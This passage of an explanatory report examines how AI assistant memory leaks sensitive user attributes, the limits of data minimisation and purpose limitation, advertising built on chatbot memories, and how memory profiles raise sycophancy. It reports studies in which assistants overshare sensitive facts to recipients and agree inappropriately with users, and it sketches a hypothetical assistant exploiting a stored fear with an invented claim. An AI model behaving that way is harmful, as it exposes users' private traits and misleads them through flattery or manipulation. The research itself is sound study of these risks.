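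Storing less did reveal less here, since both kinds of anonymization lowered leakage further than the instruction did. But they also eliminated most of the coherence that memory had added. Even after software tried to remove every clue to the 24 attributes from the summaries, the model could still guess roughly half of the attributes.

The instruction let the assistant use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred, but barred it from stating, presupposing or asking about a listed attribute unless the user raised it first. This reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. A company could add such an instruction today, whereas the stricter filter could recognise the hints only if it was given the user's true attributes.

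The instruction still depends on a list that someone has to write. The list included disability and citizenship but not religion, sexual orientation or pregnancy, so the instruction gave no protection for those. The benefit also depended on which model read the record. When Kimi K3 read Qwen's records, leakage fell only from 62 to 58 per cent, which could have been chance.

The researchers also tested other memory designs, with a different model playing the users. One system updated its notes after each conversation, overwriting or deleting old ones, and ended with leakage of 58 and 63 per cent on the two models. Another kept every summary but showed the assistant only the five most relevant to the current message, and it ended with 57 and 61 per cent. What the assistant read during a conversation seems to have mattered about as much as what it stored.

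### A pilot with eight people

Simulated users are patient and don't get suspicious or bored, so Kaneko and colleagues checked the main result with eight people, who each held 30 conversations about their own lives. Memory switched on or off every five conversations, and the participants didn't know when. They were told not to state any of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation.

By the end, the model had correctly guessed between three and six of the eight attributes for each person. It first got 31 attributes right while memory was on and 7 while it was off. For all eight people, it first got more attributes right with memory on, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. For seven of them, it correctly guessed at least one attribute they didn't remember stating.

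The pilot's eight participants also behaved much like the simulated users, letting 80 per cent of the assistant's mentions pass without correction. This makes the loop more credible, but eight people are too few to show how large the effect is. The pilot didn't test whether wrong guesses persist, because the researchers didn't record the participants' true attributes.

### Clues in a hotel booking

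Kaneko and colleagues measured what someone could learn by reading the assistant's record. A person can also learn a lot from a single message the assistant sends on a user's behalf. Suppose an assistant books a conference hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The request never mentions diabetes, but the colleague arranging the trip can easily guess that the user has it.

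*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten invented people, each with 27 ordinary memories, and ten routine tasks, such as booking a flight or planning a company dinner. The researchers then added three records pointing to one of ten sensitive attributes, such as pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. They excluded cases where the new records contained a restriction that the assistant had to respect in the task.

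Another model, acting as the recipient, read only the assistant's reply and made three guesses about the sender. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted how often it guessed the attribute correctly when the assistant had never seen the sensitive records. They tested each model with and without an instruction not to overshare.

| Model | Attribute named, no instruction | Named, with instruction | Attribute inferred, no instruction | Inferred, with instruction |
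|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

When given the instruction, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but the recipient could still often infer it. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason didn't solve the problem either.

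Deleting the names of conditions from the memory made almost no difference. In one version, the researchers removed each name but left the surrounding facts, so a tax record no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitors. With the instruction in place, the recipient's first guess about GPT-6.1 Sol's user was right 20.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent when the records could name the condition. A company that deleted the names of illnesses from its stored memories of users would have done very little to protect their privacy.

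The gap between naming and inferring depends partly on definitions. Huang and colleagues counted an attribute as named only if the reply contained a word from a short list. They counted a mention of carrying insulin on board as a clue to diabetes and a mention of observing Shabbat as a clue to Judaism, though many people would call both plain disclosures. The percentages also overstate the risk from one message, because a case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute. In addition, the model playing the recipient was instructed to look for private attributes, which a busy hotel clerk would probably not do.

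Some users would want the refrigerator anyway. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask whether the room has one, without mentioning medicine. If the message might still reveal something, the assistant should explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending it.

### Facts in the wrong setting

An assistant can also state a fact openly to someone who shouldn't know it. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested this using contextual integrity, the idea that sharing a fact can be proper in one setting and improper in another. They invented ten people with about 147 attributes each and had models write to landlords, doctors, employers and others on these people's behalf. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026, but it tested models from 2025 or earlier.

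A model mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus in a message to an emergency room and included the case number of the user's divorce in a message to a human resources department. Across five attempts at every task, GPT-5 revealed 25 per cent of the attributes to at least one wrong recipient, and it shared only 57 per cent of the information recipients needed. Qwen-3 32B revealed 69 per cent of the attributes.

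Models usually chose the right subject but included too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 82 per cent of the necessary financial facts and 14 per cent of the unnecessary ones. Telling it to be more careful made it share fewer of both.

Small risks also add up over many messages. If an assistant has probability p of revealing a fact each time it writes to the wrong person, and each message is independent, the chance that it will do so at least once in n messages is

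1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a personal detail, the chance of revealing it at least once in 40 messages is 33 per cent. In tests, the share of personal attributes that GPT-5 revealed rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40.

The same study contains good evidence for storing less. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of useful memories fixed and gradually added ones that were inappropriate for the task. GPT-5 revealed more and more of the inappropriate memories, while the share of necessary facts it passed on stayed the same.

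The test has weaknesses. GPT-5 set the standard for which facts were appropriate to share, and it was also one of the models tested. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only when read together, and that the public version of the test is missing many of its labels.

Models can learn to do better. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a small model trained to judge what suits each setting. After 48 tasks, it had revealed fewer than 5 per cent of attributes in the wrong place, compared with about 26 per cent before training. But the problem also extends beyond personal assistants. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues found that AI agents doing simulated office work revealed sensitive information in 16 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

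### How much data personalization needs

Data minimisation is hard to apply to personalization, because one more fact can almost always make an answer slightly better.

Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, tried to give the rule a testable meaning. They argued that "improving user experience" is too vague to count as a purpose under the GDPR, and that this raises doubts about whether personalization can be one at all. They proposed to measure how well a system works and then find the smallest amount of data per person, k, that keeps the loss of quality within a tolerance λ. If Lᵤ(k) is the loss for user u, the rule could take either of two forms:

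- average of Lᵤ(k) over all users ≤ λ
- Lᵤ(k) ≤ λ for every user

Suppose a film service deletes most of ten users' ratings. Its predictions stay as accurate for nine of them but become half a star worse for the other. The average loss is 0.05 stars. With a tolerance of 0.1, the service passes the first version of the rule, which limits the average loss, but fails the second, which limits each user's loss.

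Biega and colleagues found much the same with real film ratings. One common recommendation method had an error of 0.818 stars when it used all of a person's ratings. When it used only 15 ratings per person, chosen at random, the error was 0.828 stars, even though 79 per cent of the data was withheld on average. These errors are averages, however, and some people's recommendations became substantially worse.

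This is encouraging for data minimisation, with some reservations. Most people's ratings fall between 3 and 4 stars, so even a crude guess is usually close. The system also needed little data about one person because it still had the full histories of the 70 per cent of users whose data the researchers left alone.

The calculation does not determine what λ should be. If a company sets λ to allow no loss, and every fact helps a little, then every fact is necessary. Biega and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions might not reduce data collection in such a case. Applying the calculation to an assistant is even harder, because good advice has no equivalent of a star rating, and the people who would lose most from deletion may be those with unusual illnesses or jobs.

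Defenders of minimisation can reply that the purpose is too broad, and that the rule works once the company narrows it. A purpose such as "remember what I can't eat when suggesting recipes" justifies storing an allergy but not a salary. This is a good answer for a feature with a specific task, but people value a general assistant partly because they don't have to specify its tasks in advance.

### Harmless facts that add up

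Rules that protect only sensitive data are hard to apply because ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts too. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that this happens so often that nearly all personal data could count as sensitive, which would mean that most organisations are already breaking the law.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose 5 per cent of an assistant's users are pregnant. One user asks for fully cooked food, then for non-alcoholic drinks, and then for a seat near a restroom. All three were clues to pregnancy in Huang's study. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that each request is three times as common among pregnant users as among others, and that the requests are otherwise unrelated. The probability that this user is pregnant rises as follows:

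| Requests in the record | Probability of pregnancy |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One | 14% |
| Two | 32% |
| Three | 59% |

A filter that checks each entry separately would pass all three, because each reveals little on its own; many people like an aisle seat, for example. Deleting one of the three would lower the probability from 59 to 32 per cent. Deleting any clue helps in this way, so minimisation does reduce what someone can infer. But a company can't know by how much without looking at the whole record, and the number of entries is a poor guide.

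### Data needed to check for bias

The GDPR requires data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited to what is necessary. Biega and colleagues point out that adequacy can require more data, particularly about groups that a system has little data on. Wisconsin could discover that its dropout warnings raised false alarms more often for Black pupils only because it held records of their race. An assistant company that didn't know its users' gender would struggle to tell whether women were getting worse career advice than men.

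This doesn't justify storing everyone's ethnicity in the assistant's memory, because the company needs the information to test the system, not to answer questions. It could ask a sample of volunteers for their ethnicity, keep their answers separate from their accounts, and delete the answers after the test. The results would be less certain because volunteers may differ from other users, but that seems acceptable if it avoids keeping a sensitive record of everyone.

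### Limits on use

Solove concludes that the law should focus less on the kind of data an organisation holds and more on the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring it. A note that someone avoids salt is harmless in a recipe but may harm them in a message to their employer. On this view, a rule about where the note may go is more useful than classifying it as sensitive or ordinary.

The experiments give this view some support. The instruction in Kaneko's study limited how the assistant used memories without changing what was stored, and it preserved more of memory's benefit than anonymization did. Huang and colleagues recommend limiting use in another way, by filtering out memories that a task doesn't need before the assistant starts drafting. An assistant booking a dinner would then never receive the user's tax records, so they couldn't influence its message.

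But limits on use fail in ways that deletion doesn't. With the instruction not to overshare, recipients could still infer 16 to 37 per cent of attributes. A thief who copies the stored data isn't bound by the assistant's instructions. Outsiders would also have trouble checking compliance, because a user can see that an entry has gone from a settings page but not whether the software used an entry when it wrote an answer. Liability for harm gives companies a reason to be careful, but it helps only people who find out they were harmed. For example, a woman whose colleague guesses from a travel request that she is pregnant may never learn how he knew.

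The disagreement is also narrower than it appears. *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) notes that the legal principle of data minimisation covers processing and access as well as collection, and the level of detail as well as the amount of data. On this reading, the principle already bars an assistant from using tax records when it books a dinner.

Solove also supports minimisation. Schneier (2026), in *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era*, summarizes a newspaper article in which Solove lists "rigorous data minimization" among the measures he wants, along with liability for harmful algorithms and negligent design. Solove's criticism is of weak legislation. In *State Consumer Privacy Laws Are Being Corrupted by Lobbying*, he writes that the minimisation rules in American state privacy laws, apart from Maryland's, do nothing in practice. Aiello (2026),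 in *Data Minimization’s Wolf Problem*, writes that industry leaders and consumer advocates hotly contest these provisions while legislators are drafting the laws. Companies would have little reason to fight over the provisions if they could never make a difference.

An assistant company could both delete what it has no use for and limit each task to the memories it needs. To test a deletion rule, it could have a strong model guess the attributes of consenting users from their records before and after the deletion, which is similar to the measure Kaneko and colleagues used. If the guesses are nearly as good afterwards, the company has removed text without removing much information.

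## Data collected for help and used for other ends

Limits on use, which Solove prefers to limits on collection, are hardest to maintain when the organisation holding a record finds a new reason to use it. At a university in Maryland, a survey that new students thought was meant to help them became part of a plan to get some of them to leave. In Florida, a sheriff's office used school records to list children who might become criminals. AI companies face a similar temptation now that several sell advertising, because an assistant's memories are useful for choosing ads.

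### The survey at Mount St. Mary's

At orientation on 22 August 2015, Mount St. Mary's University, a small Catholic institution in Emmitsburg, Maryland, gave its first-year students a survey. It described the survey as "a very valuable tool" for discovering more about themselves and told them to answer honestly because there were no wrong answers.

The evening before, the university's president, Simon Newman, had emailed the provost: "My short term goal is to have 20-25 people leave by the 25th." The student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, published the email in January 2016 in *Mount President’s Attempt to Improve Retention Rate Included Seeking Dismissal of 20-25*. The university would count its students for the federal government on 25 September, and anyone who left before then would not affect its retention rate, the share of first-year students who return for a second year. Newman expected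 the departures to raise the rate by 4 to 5 per cent.

Suppose 500 students start and 400 of them will return, a rate of 80 per cent. If 25 of the other 100 leave before the count, the rate becomes 400/475, or 84 per cent, although no more students return than before. The rate can rise even if the university picks the wrong people. Let N be the number of students, r the original rate, d the number who leave early, and w the share of those d students who would have returned. The new rate is

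(rN − wd) / (N − d)

which is higher than r whenever w < r. In this example, 19 of the 25 could have been students who would have stayed, and the published figure would still have improved slightly.

Several senior staff objected before the students took the survey. Joshua Hochschild, then a dean, called it "highly intrusive, and misleadingly framed". Leona Sevick, the associate provost, pointed out that the university could dismiss students only for missing classes or causing a disturbance. Greg Murry, who directed the course in which students took the survey, wanted his colleagues to insist that nobody use the results to choose which students should leave.

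In September, Newman asked Murry for a list of students whose professors thought they were unlikely to complete the year successfully. Murry warned that this might remove some who would make it. By Murry's account, which another professor confirmed, Newman replied that there would be "some collateral damage" and that Murry thought of the students as "cuddly bunnies". "You just have to drown the bunnies," he said. The president's office extended the deadline to 2 October, but the staff never supplied any names. The emails are strong evidence of Newman's target, but they don't show that anyone used a student's survey answers against them.

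Dishneau's *Two college faculty fired in scandal over freshmen retention* reports that Newman did not deny the remark. He told the Washington Post that the student newspaper had mischaracterised a plan meant to serve students better, Higher Ed Dive reported. The university's board investigated and took his side. Mount St. Mary's University's *Message from the Chairman of the Board of Trustees* says the programme would find struggling students in their first six weeks and help them. It says someone would talk to a student about leaving, with a tuition refund, only if necessary.

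The refund is the strongest part of this defence, since a student who was certain to drop out in May would have been better off leaving in September with the money back. But a university trying to help such students wouldn't need to decide before classes began how many would leave, or to have them gone by the date of the count. Inside Higher Ed's *Purge at the Mount* (2016) reports that critics on the faculty thought the university was free to raise its admission standards but owed every student it admitted an effort to help them succeed.

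Newman fired two faculty members. One had tenure and the other advised the student newspaper, The College Reporter noted. The free-speech group FIRE linked the firings to the two members' criticism of the programme and reported concerns that the university might lose its accreditation. Newman resigned at the end of February 2016, and Marketplace (2016) reported that the board praised his accomplishments when it announced his departure.

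### The sheriff's list in Pasco County

In November 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a secret list of 420 schoolchildren. The office had chosen them from more than 30,000 middle and high school pupils, using an 82-page intelligence manual. The school district gave the office access to its early warning system, which tracked every pupil's grades, attendance and behaviour. The office also took histories of abuse and household violence from a state child welfare database, and added its own records of custody disputes, runaways, curfew violations and friendships.

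Its software scored each child in 16 categories and assigned one of four labels in each: on track, at risk, off track or critical. Getting a single D on a report card, being absent three times in a quarter, having suffered abuse or having a parent in prison was enough for an "at risk" label. A D alone presumably didn't put a child on the final list, since far more than 420 pupils must have had one.

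The sheriff's office didn't tell the children or their parents about the list. It said officers stationed in schools used the list only to offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and free clothes. In Washington Examiner's *Florida sheriff keeps ‘secret list’ of potentially criminal students*, a spokesperson said it was "not a list of those who may become prolific offenders". But according to Wrightslaw's *Targeted! Sheriff Secretly Uses School Records to Profile Students as “Potential Criminals”*, the manual described identifying "juveniles who are at risk of becoming prolific offenders". It also encouraged school officers to look for "the seeds of criminal activity" through their relationships with pupils. The office refused to release the list, so reporters couldn't find out how officers had treated the children on it.

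The predictions were probably poor as well. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cited, told the newspaper that the association between childhood trauma and crime was "extremely weak". School discipline was also a doubtful input, because Pasco's Black pupils and pupils with disabilities were twice as likely as others to be suspended or referred to the police. Being on the list could draw more attention from officers and so lead to more discipline.

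The best-known lawsuit concerned a related list of "prolific offenders", which the office compiled from criminal histories and social connections. About one in ten of the people on it were teenagers. Deputies went to their homes repeatedly and cited families for things like long grass. The sheriff settled in December 2024, on the eve of trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that the sheriff admitted the visits had violated the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments and promised never to resume the programme. The plaintiffs received $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. The office had told the court a year earlier that it was phasing the list out. After the settlement, it said it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe", as quoted in Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle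 Lawsuit* (2024).

In a separate case, a Florida appeal court ruled that the sheriff had unlawfully withheld records about the programme that flagged children. Southern Legal Counsel, which led the lawsuit, says the programme has been discontinued. The U.S. Department of Justice also reached a settlement with the school district over discrimination against pupils with disabilities, but the settlement did not directly address the sheriff's predictions, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*. None of these outcomes decided whether the sheriff's office had been entitled to use the school records.

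### Purpose limitation in the two cases

The same record of falling marks can help a counsellor arrange tutoring, a university president improve a statistic or a sheriff's deputy decide whom to watch. At Mount St. Mary's, the university held the data throughout, but its interest in the retention rate conflicted with the interests of students who wanted to stay. In Pasco County, the data went to an organisation whose main job was policing. More accurate predictions wouldn't have solved either problem, and might have made both plans more effective.

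Purpose limitation addresses this. The GDPR didn't apply to either institution, but it has a useful test for whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose. An organisation must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards. Using a self-discovery survey to choose students for removal would fail on context and consequences, and using a child's abuse history to predict crime would fail on nearly every factor.

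The rule works less well when the stated purpose is vague. Mount St. Mary's board called Newman's plan a "retention program". If the survey form had mentioned improving retention, he could have argued that the purpose covered his plan. He had also set his target before the students took the survey, so part of the fault was the misleading explanation they got at the start. A rule about later reuse doesn't address that, though the GDPR's transparency principle would.

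Pasco County already had rules about purpose. Officers in schools can count as "school officials" under FERPA, but Amelia Vance of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Tampa Bay Times that these officers usually can't share pupils' records with the rest of their department. Using the records in an investigation requires a parent's permission, a court order or an emergency. The district's agreement with the sheriff also limited him to "official law enforcement purposes", which covers almost anything a sheriff does. The school superintendent, Kurt Browning, hadn't known about the list and said he had to assume the sheriff's office was following the agreement. A narrower clause, such as one limiting the data to specific threats against a school, would have prohibited the list, but the district would have had to check that the sheriff was complying.

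Purpose limitation would probably have stopped Newman if the survey had come with a specific purpose. It might not have stopped the sheriff, because even the GDPR lets a country pass a law that allows data to be reused for an incompatible purpose to prevent crime, provided the law is necessary and proportionate. Newman failed because he needed professors to give him names and they wouldn't, but an automated system doesn't need that kind of cooperation.

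### Meta AI and ChatGPT

Edmodo had already used children's data from its classroom platform for advertising. AI assistants hold far more information about what a person wants, and Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) warned early that the advertising industry could move to them next.

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and ads they see on its platforms, as it had announced in October (Meta, 2025). Someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta says it doesn't show ads based on conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership.

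*Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that Meta users can adjust their ads in Ads Preferences but can't turn off the use of their AI chats. They can keep WhatsApp chats with Meta AI from shaping their other accounts by not adding WhatsApp to the same Accounts Center. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers information that other people give the AI about a user. A man who asks Meta AI how to support a friend through a divorce may therefore add to the information Meta has about that friend.

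OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and the ads had reached 89 countries by 21 October. They appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Go costs $8 a month in the United States, and the more expensive plans have no ads. ChatGPT always uses the current chat and the user's general location and language to choose ads. If personalised ads are on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and how the user has responded to earlier ads. Personalised ads are on by default where OpenAI offers them, according to Zoltan.

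| | Meta AI | ChatGPT, Free and Go plans |
|---|---|---|
| Where ads appear | Facebook and Instagram | Below answers and, in a test, while it generates images |
| What data can shape them | Typed and spoken AI chats, plus other activity on Meta's platforms | The current chat, location and language; with personalisation on, also past chats, memory and responses to ads |
| Rule for sensitive subjects | Meta doesn't base ads on chats about the listed subjects | No ads near chats about personal health, mental health or politics |
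| Control over personalisation | No switch for AI chats | Settings > Ads controls > Personalize ads |
| Control over memory in ads | None, apart from keeping WhatsApp separate | Settings > Ads controls > Past chats and memory |
| Where chats or memories don't personalise ads | EU, UK and South Korea | European Economic Area and Switzerland |

Meta's rule for sensitive subjects restricts which conversations can influence an ad, wherever it appears, while OpenAI's restricts where an ad can appear. OpenAI doesn't expressly rule out using a memory from a health conversation to choose an ad beside a later chat about holidays. Neither company's list of sensitive subjects includes debt or divorce. A list of subjects also misses indirect clues, such as several ordinary requests that together suggest a pregnancy.

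OpenAI shows no ads in ChatGPT's temporary chats or to users it identifies as under 18. A Free user can remove ads under "Change plan to go ad-free", but gets fewer messages and loses some tools, such as image generation. The same menu has a button that deletes the history and topics OpenAI has gathered for ads, and OpenAI removes this data from its servers within 30 days.

Advertisers on ChatGPT can target particular people as well as topics. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) describes running two test ads. OpenAI asked for a description of the relevant conversations and offered to match uploaded email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers to ChatGPT users. Advertisers need a list of more than 25,000 entries to target the people on it, but they can use a shorter list to exclude people. OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes the uploaded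 files within 24 hours. According to its US privacy policy, OpenAI also receives information from advertisers about what people buy. OpenAI says that advertisers never see anyone's chats, which can be true even though the company combines advertisers' data with its own.

Microsoft Copilot shows ads to some signed-in users and can use their chat history and memories. Claude, Perplexity and the Gemini app had no ads when Zoltan checked in early December, though Google had posted a job for someone to introduce ads to Gemini.

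### The case for ads

OpenAI says that ads pay for the computing power behind free and cheap access. This helps people who can't afford a subscription. The company also offers them two ways to limit the use of their data, and turning off personalisation doesn't reduce the number of messages they can send.

OpenAI's other main argument is that ads don't change the answers. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company labels ads, separates them from answers and optimises the answers for helpfulness. It also says that ads run on separate systems and that the model can't see them by default. If all this is true, it rules out the most obvious abuse, in which a user asks for the best mattress and ChatGPT recommends one because its maker paid. But as Zoltan observes, nobody outside OpenAI can verify these claims.

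In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. These signs are encouraging but weak, because the company chose the measures and people can ignore an ad without dismissing it.

Ads give OpenAI a new reason to remember more than the user needs, even if they never influence its answers. The company says ads are useful when people are comparing options or "working toward a decision", and a record of someone's past chats can help identify those moments.

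### The comparison with social media

Miranda Bogen studied advertising and social media for years and worked at Meta before moving to the Center for Democracy & Technology. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, she begins by noting that social media and AI companies both offer a service that gets better as it learns about the user. Competing language models are similar enough to be interchangeable, so AI companies have a reason to use memory to keep people from leaving. Computing is also expensive, which pushes them to find new revenue. Bogen expects them to use what they know to steer people toward purchases, political views or simply more use of the product. She also fears that an assistant will combine information from parts of life that people have kept separate, such as work emails and blood test results.

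Events since then support the part about revenue. ChatGPT's ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year within 200 days, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI*. That is about a dollar a year for each of the one billion monthly users in Cox's report, though many of them saw no ads. A company earning so little per user has plenty of room to earn more, and better targeting is one way to do that. Zach Edwards, who researches online advertising, told Cox that OpenAI was "boiling the frog", introducing changes gradually in the hope that users wouldn't notice their effect on privacy.

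The comparison is weaker on manipulation. A social media feed decides what people see before they ask for anything, and companies have often ranked posts by how much attention they attract. ChatGPT mostly answers questions and shows ads below its answers, and OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Nobody in these sources has shown that an advertiser changed an answer. Whether personalised messages persuade people better than ordinary ones is a separate question. Meta's case is closer to Bogen's warning, because Meta now uses people's conversations with its AI to help decide what appears in their social media feeds.

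### A purpose for each memory

Someone who told ChatGPT in 2024 that she had a bad back did so to get better advice. Since February 2026, that memory has potentially been available for choosing ads. Under the GDPR's test, the link between advice and advertising is weak, and people tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell a shop. The consequences are milder than losing a university place, and keeping chats from advertisers does protect users. Still, advertising looks like a new purpose that needs fresh consent, particularly for memories from before ChatGPT had ads.

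OpenAI's European privacy policy comes close to this. According to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), it relies on consent for personalised ads and on legitimate interests for generic ones. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that people will get a choice before personalised ads begin. For now, a free user in Vienna gets ads based on the current chat, while one in Chicago may get ads based on years of memories unless she changes a setting. Meta also left the EU out. European law is the most likely reason, but it also restricts targeted advertising in other ways, so the difference can't be attributed to purpose limitation alone.

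Pasco County's agreement shows how a company might get around the rule. A purpose such as "improving your experience" could cover recipes, ads and much else, just as "official law enforcement purposes" covered a list of children. An assistant could instead store each memory with limits on its use, as KC and colleagues propose. The assistant could then use a note about a bad back when giving advice, but the company could not use it for advertising unless the user agreed, and refusing would not affect anything else. Someone outside the company would also need to test whether the ad system stayed within those limits.

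### What regulators have done

Дорошенко reports in *ChatGPT заробляє мільярди на рекламі, поки ЄС готує для OpenAI «теплий» прийом* that the EU has classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine because of its 159 million users there. Under the Digital Services Act, services in that category must assess the risks they create, submit to outside audits and keep a public archive of their ads. An archive would let researchers see who is advertising and which groups they target, but not which memories were used to choose any one person's ads.

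A study by the research institute IMDEA found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to outside trackers. Spain's data protection authority then asked for a review at European level. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that rejecting cookies left about four-fifths of the third-party services active. A switch for personalised ads wouldn't prevent information from leaking out of the chat in this way.

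Montana's attorney general is leading a multi-state investigation of Muse, Meta's AI agent, over unproven reports that it profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Meta is also disputing who can enforce its $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020. Its lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

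None of these steps has settled whether a company may use an assistant's memories for advertising. OpenAI justifies even its generic ads in Europe by claiming a legitimate interest in showing them, and no authority had assessed that claim when Cornelißen wrote at the end of August.

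## How memory affects agreement and persuasion

OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, but it designed ChatGPT to use memories in them. A stored fact about a user can make an answer more useful, but it can also make the assistant too quick to agree with her or help it change her mind.

Dash and colleagues collected memory entries, including one that recorded a user's fear of failure when making career decisions. Suppose an assistant has stored this about a woman who has just been offered a job leading a team at another company. She writes that she will probably turn it down because she would be bad at it. The assistant could use the memory in four ways.

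The assistant could adapt to the user. It would assess the job as it would for anyone with her experience, but it might suggest asking how the company supports new managers, since that is what worries her.

The assistant could be sycophantic and tell her what she seems to want to hear, that declining sounds wise, even though she has already run two projects well.

It could try to persuade her to accept by citing reasons such as the pay and her two successful projects. She can check them and reject them.

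Or it could manipulate her. It might tell her that people who decline their first management job rarely get a second chance. It has no evidence for this, but the memory suggests the claim will frighten her.

Sycophancy moves the assistant towards the user's opinion, while persuasion moves the user towards the assistant's, so evidence that memory increases one is not evidence that it increases the other. Adapting and manipulating can look alike because both respond to her fear, but adapting still works if the assistant explains what it is doing. The assistant could reasonably tell her, "I mentioned support for new managers because you worry about failing." The invented claim about second chances would no longer be persuasive if the assistant admitted why it had made it.

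### Memory profiles and agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched those of the majority of three human judges 81.5 per cent of the time.

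Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, and with a memory profile that software had extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
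| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the person in about 75 per cent of its answers when it had a profile, up from 30 per cent without one. The profile held less information than the conversations it came from, but it had a much larger effect on three models. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Jain and colleagues also had to build their own profiles, because companies don't give outside developers access to their assistants' memory features for this kind of test.

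Some of the effect did not depend on information about the user. Giving the models unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Knowledge of the user had more effect on political explanations. The students rated how closely two models' explanations of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, reflected their own views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale. A slanted explanation is harder to notice than flattery because it contains no obvious compliment.

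### When agreement is wrong

A Reddit verdict is a rough guide to who was at fault, and agreeing with a user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore measured only inappropriate agreement, in which a model fails to challenge a claim it should challenge. The researchers created 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with one of 953 invented users. Fourteen models answered each message with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user.

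Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, from about 22 per cent to 29. It rose in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase was just as large when the stakes were high as when they were moderate.

The effect weakened to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent of messages from those who seemed open to it. The woman with the job offer would probably get a more honest answer if she asked for objections to her plan.

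Seven points is much less than the increases Jain and colleagues found in several models. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and Jain's profiles came with an instruction to personalize. Bhattacharjee's users were also synthetic, so the seven-point figure measures how models respond to a profile in a test, not how often real users get bad answers. Both studies support the narrower claim that a profile can make a model less willing to disagree. The results for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest this isn't inevitable.

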